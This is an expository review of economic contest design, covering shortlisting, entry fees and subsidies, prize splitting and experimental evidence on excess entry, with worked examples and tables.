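Suppose three people register, the strongest two become finalists, and abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Consider someone with an ability of 0.5. Before the selection, each rival is equally likely to be stronger or weaker, so both are weaker a quarter of the time, both are stronger a quarter of the time, and there is one of each half the time. If this person becomes a finalist, they can rule out the case in which both rivals are stronger, because they would then have missed the shortlist. The other finalist is weaker only if both rivals are weaker, which now has probability 1/3.

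Making the shortlist therefore lowers the chance that the other finalist is weaker than this person, which was even at first. But it raises this person's chance of winning, which would be only a quarter in an open contest, where they would have to beat both rivals.

Sun and colleagues' formula puts the chance that the other finalist is weaker at 1/5. Their proof treats a person's own selection as giving no information about anyone else's ability. But if a given rival is stronger, our contestant becomes a finalist only when the third person is weaker, which happens half the time. The proof omits this factor of 1/2, so it gives stronger rivals twice the weight they should have. This also makes selection appear to lower the contestant's chance of winning, from 1/4 to 1/5.

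The same step changes how hard people work. If all three compete for a prize of W, effort rises with ability x at the rate 2Wx². For two finalists, both papers divide this rate by a number J:

- Liu and colleagues use J = 2x − x², the chance that someone with ability x makes the shortlist, which is never above 1.
- Sun and colleagues use J = 2 − 2x + x², which is never below 1.

With a prize of 100, the formulas give these efforts.

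| Ability | All three compete | Two finalists, 2022 formula | Two finalists, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| 0.8 | 34.1 | 29.2 | 44.3 |
| 1.0 | 66.7 | 61.4 | 77.3 |

Both papers assume that contestants use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. Bayes' rule gives 1/3, so the 2022 theorem doesn't follow from its assumptions. Sun and colleagues did notice that the theorem conflicted with earlier work. Moldovanu and Sela had found in 2006 that, with many contestants and linear costs, splitting contestants at random into two groups and admitting the best of each could raise the highest effort.

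### When the formula stops working

Liu and colleagues' 2025 paper corrects the beliefs, but its formula doesn't give an equilibrium with four or more registrants. For example, with ten registrants, evenly spread abilities and a prize of 100, a finalist with an ability of 1 would spend 166 under the formula, and would do better to make no effort. The formula does give an equilibrium with three registrants, so the figures above stand. Liu and colleagues check that effort is positive and rises with ability, but this doesn't guarantee that nobody would gain by choosing a different effort.

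The paper's largest claims depend on this formula. To maximize total effort, the paper recommends a longer shortlist, with equal prizes for every finalist except the last. The best length is about 15% of registrants when abilities are spread evenly from zero, and never more than about 32% when the field is large. The paper also finds that total effort under this design grows in proportion to the number of registrants. But if ability has an upper limit, total effort must have one too, because contestants who are free to do nothing won't spend more than the whole prize between them on average.

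In their 2026 paper, the same researchers say that earlier shortlist models, including their own, often can't guarantee an equilibrium. They solve the problem by having the sponsor announce the cut-off, which is the ability of the best person left out. Each finalist then knows nothing about the others except that their abilities are above the cut-off. Weak and strong finalists therefore have the same beliefs about a given rival, and the contest becomes an ordinary all-pay auction with private abilities, which always has an equilibrium.

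When very many people register, the finalists are all close to the highest possible ability. They are then almost equal, and as in the all-pay auction between equals, their total spending averages the whole prize however many there are. What changes is how much of it goes into the best entry. With n finalists, the highest effort averages a share of the prize equal to

n/(2n − 1),

if we measure ability so that the maximum is 1. This is two-thirds with two finalists and three-fifths with three, and it approaches one-half as the shortlist grows. An open contest also gives one-half in the limit, so a shortlist of two raises the highest effort by a third.

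Liu and colleagues prove that with linear costs the length of the shortlist does not affect total effort in this model. Total effort equals the prize times the expected ability of the second-best registrant. A sponsor who wants only the best entry should therefore choose two finalists, while one who values all the work equally has no reason to prefer one shortlist length over another.

With three registrants, we can compare a secret cut-off with an announced one. Abilities are again spread evenly and the prize is 100.

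| Contest | Expected highest effort | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 33.3 | 50 |
| Two finalists, cut-off announced | 35.4 | 50 |
| Two finalists, cut-off secret | 42.5 | 62.1 |

Secrecy produces more effort here because a strong finalist expects a stronger rival than a weak finalist does. Someone with an ability of 1 always makes the shortlist, and expects the other finalist to have an ability of about 0.67. Someone with an ability of 0.2 makes it only if at least one of the others is weaker, and expects the other finalist to have an ability of about 0.55. Announcing the cut-off removes this difference, so the sponsor gets less effort in this example but can predict what contestants will do however many register.

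When the number of registrants is limited, the best number of finalists depends on how ability is distributed. If abilities are spread evenly starting at zero, two finalists are best however many people register. But Liu and colleagues also describe a population in which 99% of people have almost no ability and 1% are close to the maximum. With a moderate number of registrants from that population, a shortlist of more than two can produce a higher top effort.

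### Choosing finalists from imperfect information

Sponsors rarely see ability directly. According to Sun and colleagues, the start-up investor Y Combinator uses a short application form to pick about the top 7% of applicants for interview. The organisers of contests on Kaggle, a data-science website, can look at registrants' ratings. A sponsor who relies on such evidence may leave out the best contestant.

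Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the sponsor a score that was 60% true ability and 40% random noise drawn from the same distribution as ability. In all three ability distributions they tried, two finalists chosen by this score still produced a higher top effort than an open contest, and one nearly as high as two finalists chosen by true ability.

They call this a large amount of noise, but the score still correlates with ability at 0.83. A short application form might be much less accurate. They also leave the theory of noisy selection to future work.

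To see how much a sponsor could lose, suppose ten people register, abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the prize is 100. The table gives the expected highest effort in two cases. In the first, the sponsor's ranking is perfect and the cut-off is public. In the second, the ranking is worthless and everyone knows it.

| Finalists | Perfect ranking | Worthless ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.3 | 25 |
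| 5 | 47.1 | 40 |
| 10 | 45 | 45 |

Compared with an open contest, a perfect shortlist of two gains 10.3 and a random one loses 20. The random shortlist leaves out the best person 80% of the time, and its finalists have less reason to work because their only rival may be weak.

Now suppose the ranking is sometimes perfect and otherwise worthless, and the finalists find out which before they start work. A shortlist of two then beats an open contest only if the ranking is perfect at least 66% of the time. A shortlist of five is never the best choice here, because two finalists do better when the ranking is reliable enough to justify a shortlist, and an open contest does better when it isn't.

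A sponsor without ratings could hold a preliminary round and choose finalists by its results. But contestants would then have to consider how their first-round effort affects what they learn from advancing. Sun and colleagues conclude that no equilibrium exists in which everyone follows the same strategy and more able contestants work harder in both rounds. Their proof uses the mistaken beliefs described above, so it doesn't settle whether such an equilibrium exists.

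These models leave out luck and fixed entry costs, both of which affect how accurate a ranking must be to justify a shortlist. If results depend partly on luck, each exclusion also removes a chance of an exceptional entry, so the ranking must be more accurate. If entry is expensive, a shortlist saves the entry costs of everyone it excludes, so a sponsor who cares about total surplus could accept a less accurate ranking.

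## When paying people to enter is better

A shortlist is useful only if more people want to compete than the sponsor needs. When entry is expensive, a sponsor may struggle to attract even two contestants. The US Department of Defense subsidises the research that contractors do while competing for its contracts, and Fu and Lu ask when a sponsor should subsidise contestants instead of charging them a fee.

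### Paying for a second contestant

As before, Fu and Lu's sponsor has a fixed budget and wants as much total effort as possible. It can add to the budget by charging entry fees or spend part of it on subsidizing entry. People decide one at a time whether to enter, and each sees how many have already entered.

Suppose a lottery contest has a budget of 125 and entry costs 40. If two people competed for a prize of 125, each would expect to gain 31.25 after effort, which is less than the entry cost, so the second stays out. The sponsor then pays 125 to an unopposed entrant who makes no effort. It would do better to offer a prize of 90 and pay each entrant 17.5. Two people would then enter and each put in 22.5 units of effort. Each would expect 45 in winnings plus the 17.5 subsidy, which exactly covers their effort and entry costs. A third person would lose 12.5 by joining.

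No other division of the budget produces more total effort. Contestants who break even spend everything the sponsor pays them on entry or effort, so with a budget of G, n entrants and an entry cost of f, total effort is G − nf. Fewer entrants means more total effort, but a single entrant makes no effort, so the maximum is G − 2f, with two entrants.

In a lottery contest, the sponsor gets this total by paying each entrant 2f − G/2. If this amount is negative, each entrant pays the sponsor a fee instead.

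| Entry cost | Fee or subsidy for each entrant | Prize | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fee of 52.5 | 230 | 115 |
| 31.25 | Neither | 125 | 62.5 |
| 40 | Subsidy of 17.5 | 90 | 45 |
| 60 | Subsidy of 57.5 | 10 | 5 |

The fee becomes a subsidy when entry costs more than a quarter of the budget, because two contestants competing for the whole budget would each expect to make a quarter of it. If entry costs more than half the budget, the sponsor can't afford to attract two people.

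The entry cost above which a subsidy is necessary is higher when effort has less influence on who wins, because contestants then work less and keep more of the prize. If a contestant's weight in the draw is the square root of their effort, a subsidy is necessary only when entry costs more than 46.9. If entry costs 40, the sponsor would charge each entrant 27.5 and offer a prize of 180. Total effort would again be 45.

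Fu and Lu suggest that subsidies suit military research, which needs a large initial investment. Civilian firms can often reuse their equipment, so they lose less of their spending if they don't win. But in the lottery model, even a military sponsor should pay only to get a second firm. A third would be worth paying for only if it brought some other benefit, such as encouraging the others to search harder. Ozdenoren and Erkurt report that Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor count this encouragement separately from the new firm's own contribution when they study entry subsidies.

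### When people decide at the same time

Fu, Jiao and Lu (2015), in *Contests with endogenous entry*, consider N people who, as in Ghosh and McAfee's model, decide simultaneously without knowing who else will enter. Each enters with probability p, and the sponsor keeps the prize if nobody does. Since entrants break even on average, and if a unit of effort costs 1,

expected total effort = W[1 − (1 − p)^N] − Npf.

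The first term is the prize money the sponsor expects to pay, and the second is the expected cost of entry. The formula doesn't depend on how the sponsor picks the winner, so its maximum is an upper bound on what any such contest can produce.

One more entrant makes the sponsor pay out the prize only if nobody else has entered. The best p therefore satisfies

W(1 − p)^(N − 1) = f.

This entry rate best balances the risk of an empty contest against the money spent on entry. Ghosh and McAfee's equation for free entry gives the same rate, so an all-pay auction reaches the upper bound without a fee or a subsidy. The table shows the result for a prize of 125 and an entry cost of 40.

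| People invited | Chance that each enters | Average number of entrants | Chance that nobody enters | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 1.36 | 10% | 57.8 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.30 | 18% | 50.3 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.26 | 22% | 47.1 |
| 10 | 12% | 1.19 | 28% | 42.2 |
| Unlimited | – | 1.14 | 32% | 39.4 |

If the sponsor invites two people and pays no subsidy, it gets more effort than the 45 it got by subsidising two certain entrants. Anyone who enters has a 32% chance of being the only entrant, and that chance is worth 40, which covers the entry cost. Fewer people also bear that cost on average. But one contest in ten has no entrants, which matters to a sponsor who must have an entry.

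In the 2011 version of the paper, Fu and colleagues prove that once an equal share of the prize is worth less than the entry cost, the upper bound falls as the sponsor invites more people. In the example this happens at four people, so the sponsor should never invite more than four. The theorem doesn't establish whether a smaller number would be better, but in this example two is best.

### How closely the result should depend on effort

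An all-pay auction can fall short of the upper bound if each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. Contestants in the auction choose their effort at random, so some work very hard while others do little. The sponsor would get more for the same money if everyone worked equally hard.

Suppose effort x costs x², the sponsor invites two people, and a contestant's weight in the draw is x^r. A higher r makes the result depend more on effort. The prize is still 125 and entry still costs 40. Any fees go into the prize, and any subsidies come out of it.

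| r | Expected total effort without a transfer | Best transfer to or from each entrant | Expected total effort with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | Fee of 62.5 | 9.65 |
| 2 | 9.65 | None | 9.65 |
| 3 | 9.4 | Subsidy of 20.8 | 9.65 |

When r is 1, both people enter every time and keep some rent, which the fee turns into prize money. When r is 3, they expect such fierce competition that each enters only 78% of the time, and the subsidy raises this to 91%. An all-pay auction without a transfer would produce only 8.4. A sponsor could also change r, for example by using more expert judges or giving less weight to subjective criteria. So whether a fee or a subsidy is better can depend on the judging as well as on the cost of entry.

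These results seem to conflict with Ghosh and McAfee's case for a fee because the two papers treat unspent prize money differently. In Ghosh and McAfee's two-person example, the sponsor keeps its average payment at 9.9, so it has to offer more whenever somebody enters. If it instead puts in 10 each time and adds the fees to the prize, a fee of 1 lowers total quality from 8.10 to 8.03, though the expected best entry still improves from 5.67 to 5.84. The stronger argument for a fee therefore applies to a sponsor who runs many contests and can carry an unclaimed prize over to the next one.

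### When people choose only whether to enter

A larger prize can't improve a good picture of a volcano that a photographer has already taken, but it may persuade them to submit it. In *Behavioral Mechanism Design*, Ghosh and Kleinberg (2014) study contests in which people know the quality of what they would submit and decide only whether to enter. The model could also describe people who always do their best once they enter. Ghosh and Kleinberg cite a field experiment on Google Answers, a website where people paid for answers, in which larger rewards brought more answers but not better ones.

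If entry costs everyone the same, people enter when their quality is above some cut-off. Someone at the cut-off would lose to every other entrant, so with a single prize they win only if nobody else enters. With three equal prizes, they win a prize if no more than two others enter.

Suppose ten people might enter, entry costs 5, and the sponsor has 20 to give away. Each entry's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a contest with no entries counts as zero quality.

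| Prizes | Chance that each person enters | Chance that nobody enters | Expected best | Average paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 | 14% | 21% | 74.2 | 15.7 |
| Two of 10 | 18% | 14% | 80.6 | 14.2 |
| Three of 6.67 | 20% | 11% | 82.6 | 12.0 |

The best of the ten people enters whenever anybody does, so extra prizes improve the best result only by making an empty contest less likely. They also save money here, because a single prize of 20 often goes to somebody who would have entered for much less, while second and third prizes sometimes go unclaimed. But dividing the money into four prizes of 5 would make participation collapse, because a prize that small would cover the entry cost only for someone certain to win one.

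Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that some number of equal prizes is always best when entry costs everyone the same. A single prize is best only if

W/f ≤ (1 + 1/(N − 1))^(N − 1).

The limit is 2.58 for ten people and never exceeds about 2.72, however many people there are. A sponsor whose budget is many times the entry cost should therefore reward several people.

The advice to pay people to enter can be badly wrong if people choose how hard to work. In Ghosh and McAfee's two-person example, adding a second prize cut the expected quality of the best entry by more than half. Liu and colleagues also recommend a single prize when the goal is the highest individual effort. With a fixed budget, money spent attracting weak entrants can't be used to reward good work.

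The case for equal prizes also depends on people knowing their own quality and facing the same entry cost. If entry costs vary, and the best people may have the highest costs, Ghosh and Kleinberg can't say in general which prizes are best. But they prove that a single prize always produces an expected best result at least a third as good as that from the best possible set of prizes.

### When entry costs are private

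A company that offers a reward for finding a flaw in its software may not know how much time each searcher would have to give up. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model this problem. People know their own cost of searching but not anyone else's. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding the flaw, and the company gives the prize to one of the finders at random. People search if their costs are below a cut-off, which equals

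W × (chance that somebody finds the flaw)/(expected number of searchers).

Inviting more people lowers the cut-off, because each searcher is less likely to get the prize. It can even lower the chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, where nearly everyone's cost is close to the value of the prize, the chance of success falls from 31.1% with two people invited to 29.2% with four. Gersbach and colleagues show that this can't happen if the flaw is hard enough to find, since another searcher then reduces the others' chances only slightly.

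Even an unlimited crowd may not be enough to ensure that someone finds the flaw. Suppose the prize is 100, search costs are spread evenly from 25 to 125, and each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. The probability that someone finds it is 48% with ten people invited, 74% with 100, and 79% with 2,000. However many are invited, the probability never rises above 79.7%, because so many people are competing for the same 100 that only those with costs near 25 search.

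To do better, the company has to spend more. In a very large crowd, it could raise the chance of success to 98% either by doubling the prize or by keeping the prize at 100 and paying each searcher 12.5, half the lowest cost. Either policy costs the company about 196 on average, compared with 80 before, because searchers have no rent left and the company has to cover their costs. Judged by total surplus, the original prize attracts too many people if finding the flaw is worth less than about 246. If it is worth more, the prize is too small and attracts too few people, which a subsidy can correct.

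Splitting the prize would reduce participation in this model. If only one person finds the flaw, second and third prizes go unclaimed, so searchers as a group expect to receive less. Gersbach and colleagues note that Sarne and Lepioshkin found the same in 2017 for contests where people learn the quality of their work only after entering. But extra prizes raised participation in Ghosh and Kleinberg's model because people at the cut-off knew they would come last.

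### Contests that compete for the same people

A marathon may also need to attract runners who could enter another race on the same day. In Azmat and Möller's *Competition amongst Contests*, the organizers of two contests with equal budgets choose their prizes, and each contestant must then pick one contest to enter. Entry is free.

*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) finds that an organiser who wants participation can always do best with some number of equal prizes. If both organisers want as many participants as possible and effort alone decides who wins, they each offer several. With seven contestants, each contest gives four prizes, each worth a quarter of its budget. Contestants compete less hard when the prizes are equal, so they keep more of the money. If luck alone decides who wins, each contest offers a single prize.

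Each contest still attracts half the contestants on average, as it would if both offered one prize. Organisers use generous prizes to draw people from the other contest, so such prizes don't show that too few people compete overall. In the cases that Azmat and Möller analyse, organisers who want to maximise total effort do better with a single prize, because with more prizes the loss of effort outweighs the gain in participation.

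### Fee or subsidy

Most of the arguments for a fee depend on the remaining contestants working harder for a larger prize. *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) finds that a positive submission fee also raises the expected best performance when contestants choose how much risk to take. If the organiser wants the highest total performance, the best fee is either the largest or the smallest possible.

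The table compares the main models. Several equal prizes also move money from the winner to weaker entrants, though they are not strictly a subsidy.

| Model | Objective | Do entrants choose their effort? | Entry cost | Potential entrants | What the model favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Lu, lottery contest | Total effort | Yes | Positive, but below a quarter of the budget | Three or more, deciding in turn | Fee |
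| Fu and Lu, lottery contest | Total effort | Yes | Between a quarter and half of the budget | Three or more, deciding in turn | Subsidy |
| Fu and colleagues | Total effort | Yes | More than an equal share of the prize | Fixed number, deciding at once | Fee if the result depends too little on effort, subsidy if too much |
| Ghosh and McAfee | Best entry | Yes | Positive | Fixed number, deciding at once | Small fee, if marginal cost rises more slowly than total cost in percentage terms |
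| Ghosh and McAfee, exponential costs and a large budget | Average quality, counting non-entrants as zero | Yes | Positive | Two in the worked example | Subsidy |
| Ghosh and Kleinberg | Best entry | No | Same for everyone and small compared with the budget | Too many for the budget to cover all their costs | Several equal prizes |
| Gersbach and colleagues | Chance of success | No | Private | Any number | One prize, with a larger prize or a subsidy if success is valuable enough |
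| Azmat and Möller | Participation | Yes | None | Three or more, choosing between contests | Several equal prizes if effort decides the result |

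## Whether people enter as often as the theory predicts

The fees and subsidies in the earlier sections are based on the assumption that people enter until one more entrant would expect to lose money. If people enter more readily than that, a fee calculated this way lets in too many. Economists have tested the assumption in laboratory contests, where they know the prize, the cost of entering and what each person could have earned by staying out.

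Such tests check whether entry exceeds the equilibrium number, whereas the models predict that the equilibrium number itself exceeds the efficient one. In the earlier one-draw example, a prize of 24 attracts twelve entrants, twice the number that maximises total surplus. None of the twelve has made a mistake, because each pays 2 for a one-in-twelve chance of 24 and so breaks even on average. If fifteen people entered, each would pay 2 for a chance worth 1.6 and would have done better to stay out.

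### When skill decides who wins

In the simplest entry experiments, an entrant's payoff depends only on how many others enter. As Morgan, Orzen and Sefton recount in *Endogenous entry in contests* (2010), Kahneman found in 1988 that the number of entrants was very close to the prediction. Later experiments found slightly more entrants than predicted when the predicted number was low, and slightly fewer when it was high.

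In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) made the payoff also depend on rank. In groups of 12 to 16, each person decided whether to enter a market with room for two to eight successful firms. The successful entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for two, entrants as a group break even when seven enter, because five losses of $10 cancel the $50. Ranks were random in some rounds and depended on entrants' scores on puzzles or a quiz in others.

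More people entered when skill decided the ranks. The difference was larger in sessions where people had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, and there the entrants usually lost money as a group. They forecast fairly accurately how many people would enter, and many expected entrants as a whole to lose but thought that they themselves would do better. The volunteers seemed to forget that the others had also volunteered because they thought they were good, which Camerer and Lovallo called "reference group neglect".

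Overconfidence doesn't always produce too many entrants. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered when the task looked easy and too few when it looked hard. People thought mostly about how well they would do themselves and gave too little weight to how easy or hard the task would be for everyone else. Grieco and Hogarth argue that excess entry occurs because people like taking uncertain bets on subjects they feel they know, not because they are overconfident.

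### A lottery contest or a sure payment

Morgan, Orzen and Sefton removed skill from the decision. They put 102 Nottingham undergraduates into groups of six for 50 rounds. In each round, a person could take a sure 10 points or enter a lottery contest. The prize was 50 points in some sessions and 200 in others. Entrants gave up the 10 points, so that is the entry cost f, and theory predicts two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one. Everyone had 15 seconds to decide and could see how many others had already entered.

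In the second half of the experiment, the small prize attracted 2.5 entrants on average and the large one 3.7. Those who competed for the small prize earned about 5% less than the 110 points they could have had by staying out. That loss is about half of the 10 points they gave up by entering, and the percentage is small because the 110 points include the 100 that everybody started each round with. Those who competed for the large prize earned about 10% more than they would have by staying out, but the number of entrants did not rise over time.

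Contestants also departed from the theory after entering, by bidding too much for the small prize. In theory, when two people compete for that prize, each should earn 2.5 points more than the sure payment. They instead earned 9.5 points less in the first half and 2.7 points less in the second. Sheremeta (2013) describes such overbidding as common in a review of contest experiments. With the large prize, experienced contestants bid about as much as predicted or less. They could spend at most 100 points, half the value of the prize, and Morgan and colleagues note that earlier experiments with prizes larger than contestants' budgets also found low bids.

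Late entry may have added to the crowding. In small-prize contests that ended with two entrants, the first usually entered within seconds, while the second often waited until the last moment. If two people both wait until then, both can enter when entry was worthwhile for only one of them.

In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019), people decided simultaneously whether to enter. The 216 students, also in groups of six, competed for 120 points or took a sure payment of 6 or 48. In half the sessions, entrants learned before bidding how many rivals they had. The table covers the last 15 of 40 rounds.

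| Sure payment | Entrants knew the number of rivals | Predicted entry rate | Observed entry rate | Predicted bid | Average bid | Most that entrants kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 77% | 57% | 19.9 | 35.4 | −0.5 |
| 6 | No | 77% | 48% | 19.9 | 44.6 | −2.6 |
| 48 | Yes | 23% | 37% | 20.5 | 45.7 | 7.8 |
| 48 | No | 23% | 36% | 20.5 | 28.9 | 26.8 |

The last column estimates entrants' average earnings by dividing the prize by the average number of entrants and subtracting the average bid. The estimate is slightly too high when nobody entered in some rounds. When staying out paid 48 points, entrants who knew the number of rivals earned fewer than 8 on average. When it paid 6, fewer people entered than the theory predicts, but entrants bid so much that they still earned no more than they would have by staying out.

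The highest bids came from people who had given up a certain 48 points to enter and then learned that they had exactly one rival. They bid almost 70 on average, more than twice the predicted 30. Someone who bids 70 and wins gains 50, only 2 more than they gave up. Boosey and colleagues attribute the high bids to both pleasure in winning and regret. In their explanation, people who have given up a large payment try hard to win so that entering will not turn out to have been a mistake.

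### A contest with nothing to do but enter

For *Understanding Over Participation in Simple Contests* (2018), Levy and Sarne recruited 4,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person in a contest received 4 cents and could give it up to compete. A computer then drew a random score for every entrant, and the highest score won the prize. Competing involved no bids or skill, so each person's only decision was whether to enter.

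Other people could buy a ticket for a lottery with no rivals, at the same price and with the same chance of winning as in the contest. If people enter contests because they enjoy beating others, fewer should buy the ticket than enter the contest. The table shows the contests in which everyone decided at the same time whether to enter.

| People | Prize (cents) | Predicted entry rate | Observed entry rate | Bought the matching lottery ticket | Value of the chance (cents) |
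|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 51% | 76% | 79% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5 | 20% | 52% | 55% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 48% | 74% | 62% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 20% | 58% | 59% | 2.0 |

In every contest, more than half the people gave up 4 cents for a chance worth 3 cents or less. About as many did so when there was nobody to beat. Levy and Sarne conclude that competition isn't the cause, and that the most likely cause is a taste for risk. Each person made a single decision and stood to lose only a cent or two on average, so the result is weak evidence of whether a firm would spend millions on a poor bet.

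### Which explanation fits

Overconfidence is a well-supported explanation for excess entry when ability decides the result. It can't explain why people overpay for a computer's random draw, although people in a lottery contest might still overestimate what their own effort will achieve.

Pleasure in competing would explain why people accept low earnings in the small-prize contest, but not why they pass up higher earnings in the large-prize one. Morgan and colleagues considered whether the small contest might attract only the keenest competitors, while the large one also drew less keen people. To check, they compared small-prize and large-prize contests that each had three entrants. In the second half, contestants for the small prize earned 7.1 points less than the sure payment, and those for the large prize earned 12.2 more. A stable taste for competing, or for risk, should have produced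 similar behaviour in both.

People may also misjudge how many others will enter. Boosey and colleagues asked people to guess the number before an extra final round. The guesses were inaccurate, even among people who had been shown the number of entrants whenever they entered earlier rounds. But in Morgan and colleagues' experiment, too many people entered for the small prize even though they could watch the number of entrants on their screens. In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, people had a fair idea of how many rivals they would face but misjudged how good those rivals were.

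Excessive bidding makes entry less profitable, so it should reduce the number of entrants if people foresee it. This may have happened when the sure payment was 6, but when the payment was 48, people both entered too often and bid too much.

Ordinary error accounts for more of the pattern. If people usually choose the better option but sometimes slip, actual entry will fall below a predicted rate of 77% and rise above a predicted rate of 23%. Boosey and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, which predicts entry rates of about 54% and 36%, close to what they observed. It predicted bids much less accurately. Morgan and colleagues' version also fits the entry decisions, but it implies so much error that someone choosing between 100 and 110 points would take the 100 about a third of the time, which they found hard to believe.

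Random error alone can't explain Levy and Sarne's result either. It wouldn't make people choose the worse of two options more than half the time, yet most people in their experiment chose the worse one. A liking for small gambles seems necessary as well. This is consistent with an experiment by Morgan, Orzen and colleagues, *Strategic and Natural Risk in Entrepreneurship*, which, according to Boosey and colleagues' summary, found excessive entry when returns depended on luck as well as on what rivals did.

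The evidence on entry comes from a small number of experiments, mostly with students. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2025) cites eight experiments on contests where the number of entrants varies, none later than 2020. *Overbidding in Contests* (Sylwestrzak, 2025) reports a newer online experiment with 222 people, but it is about how much contestants spend.

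### What this means for the fee

The cause matters to a sponsor because each possible cause changes the fee in a different way. Suppose the sponsor of the one-draw contest offers a prize of 24 and wants six entrants. Each of the six can expect to win 4 and spends 2 on a draw, so the sponsor calculates a fee of 2, which leaves them no expected gain. A seventh entrant would expect to lose money. The table shows what happens if people depart from the theory.

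| How people depart from the theory | Entrants at a fee of 2 | Highest fee that six will pay |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | 6 | 2 |
| Each thinks their chance of winning is 50% higher than it is | 9 | 4 |
| Each expects two-thirds as many entrants as there will be | 9 | 4 |
| Each enjoys competing as much as receiving 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Each will spend 1 more than necessary, and knows it | 4 | 1 |
| Each will spend 1 more than necessary, and doesn't know it | 6 | 2 |

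Overconfidence and neglect of rivals require the same fee, but the sponsor can also correct neglect by publishing the number of entrants while people can still withdraw. The original fee of 2 then works. Publishing the number would not help people who know how many rivals they have but are overconfident about beating them.

A fee of 4 limits the field to six overconfident entrants, each of whom pays 6 in total for a chance worth 4. The sponsor collects 24 in fees, enough to pay the whole prize. But if people learn their true chances, only four will enter at that fee. A sponsor who runs repeated contests would have to lower the fee as contestants gain experience to keep six entrants.

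If people enjoy competing, the right fee depends on whether total surplus includes that enjoyment. If it doesn't, the sponsor should raise the fee to 3 to keep six entrants. If it does, a draw has a net cost of only 1, and the best number of entrants rises from six to nine. A fee of about 1.7 is then enough, which is less than the sponsor first calculated.

If people don't foresee that they will overspend, the right number enter at a fee of 2, but each entrant loses 1. If they do foresee it, two of the six stay out because of the same fee.

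In a three-person contest run by Duffy and colleagues, theory predicts that an entry fee of about 11 is the most profitable for the sponsor. That fee brought in 133 in fees and bids instead of the predicted 99, but a fee of 40, the most profitable of the six they tested, brought in 165. At 40, theory predicts that half the people will enter, but 69% did, and entrants bid an average of 39 instead of 18. Together, the three contestants lost at least 65 on average. Nearly a fifth of all the subjects paid a fee of 110 to compete for the prize of 100.

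Duffy and colleagues suggest that sponsors treat the calculated fee as a minimum, which suits a sponsor who wants revenue and doesn't mind contestants losing money. But their subjects faced each fee only once, and Morgan and colleagues' subjects cut their bids with practice, so repeated contests might bring in less revenue.

A high fee is riskier for a sponsor who needs a particular number of contestants. With two people and a fee of 25, the theory predicts that both will always enter, but each entered only 73% of the time. If they decide independently, the sponsor gets both contestants in only about 53% of contests and nobody in 7%. Even with no fee, only 90% entered. A sponsor who follows Fullerton and McAfee's advice to admit two contestants therefore needs a firm commitment from both, or a reserve ready to fill in.
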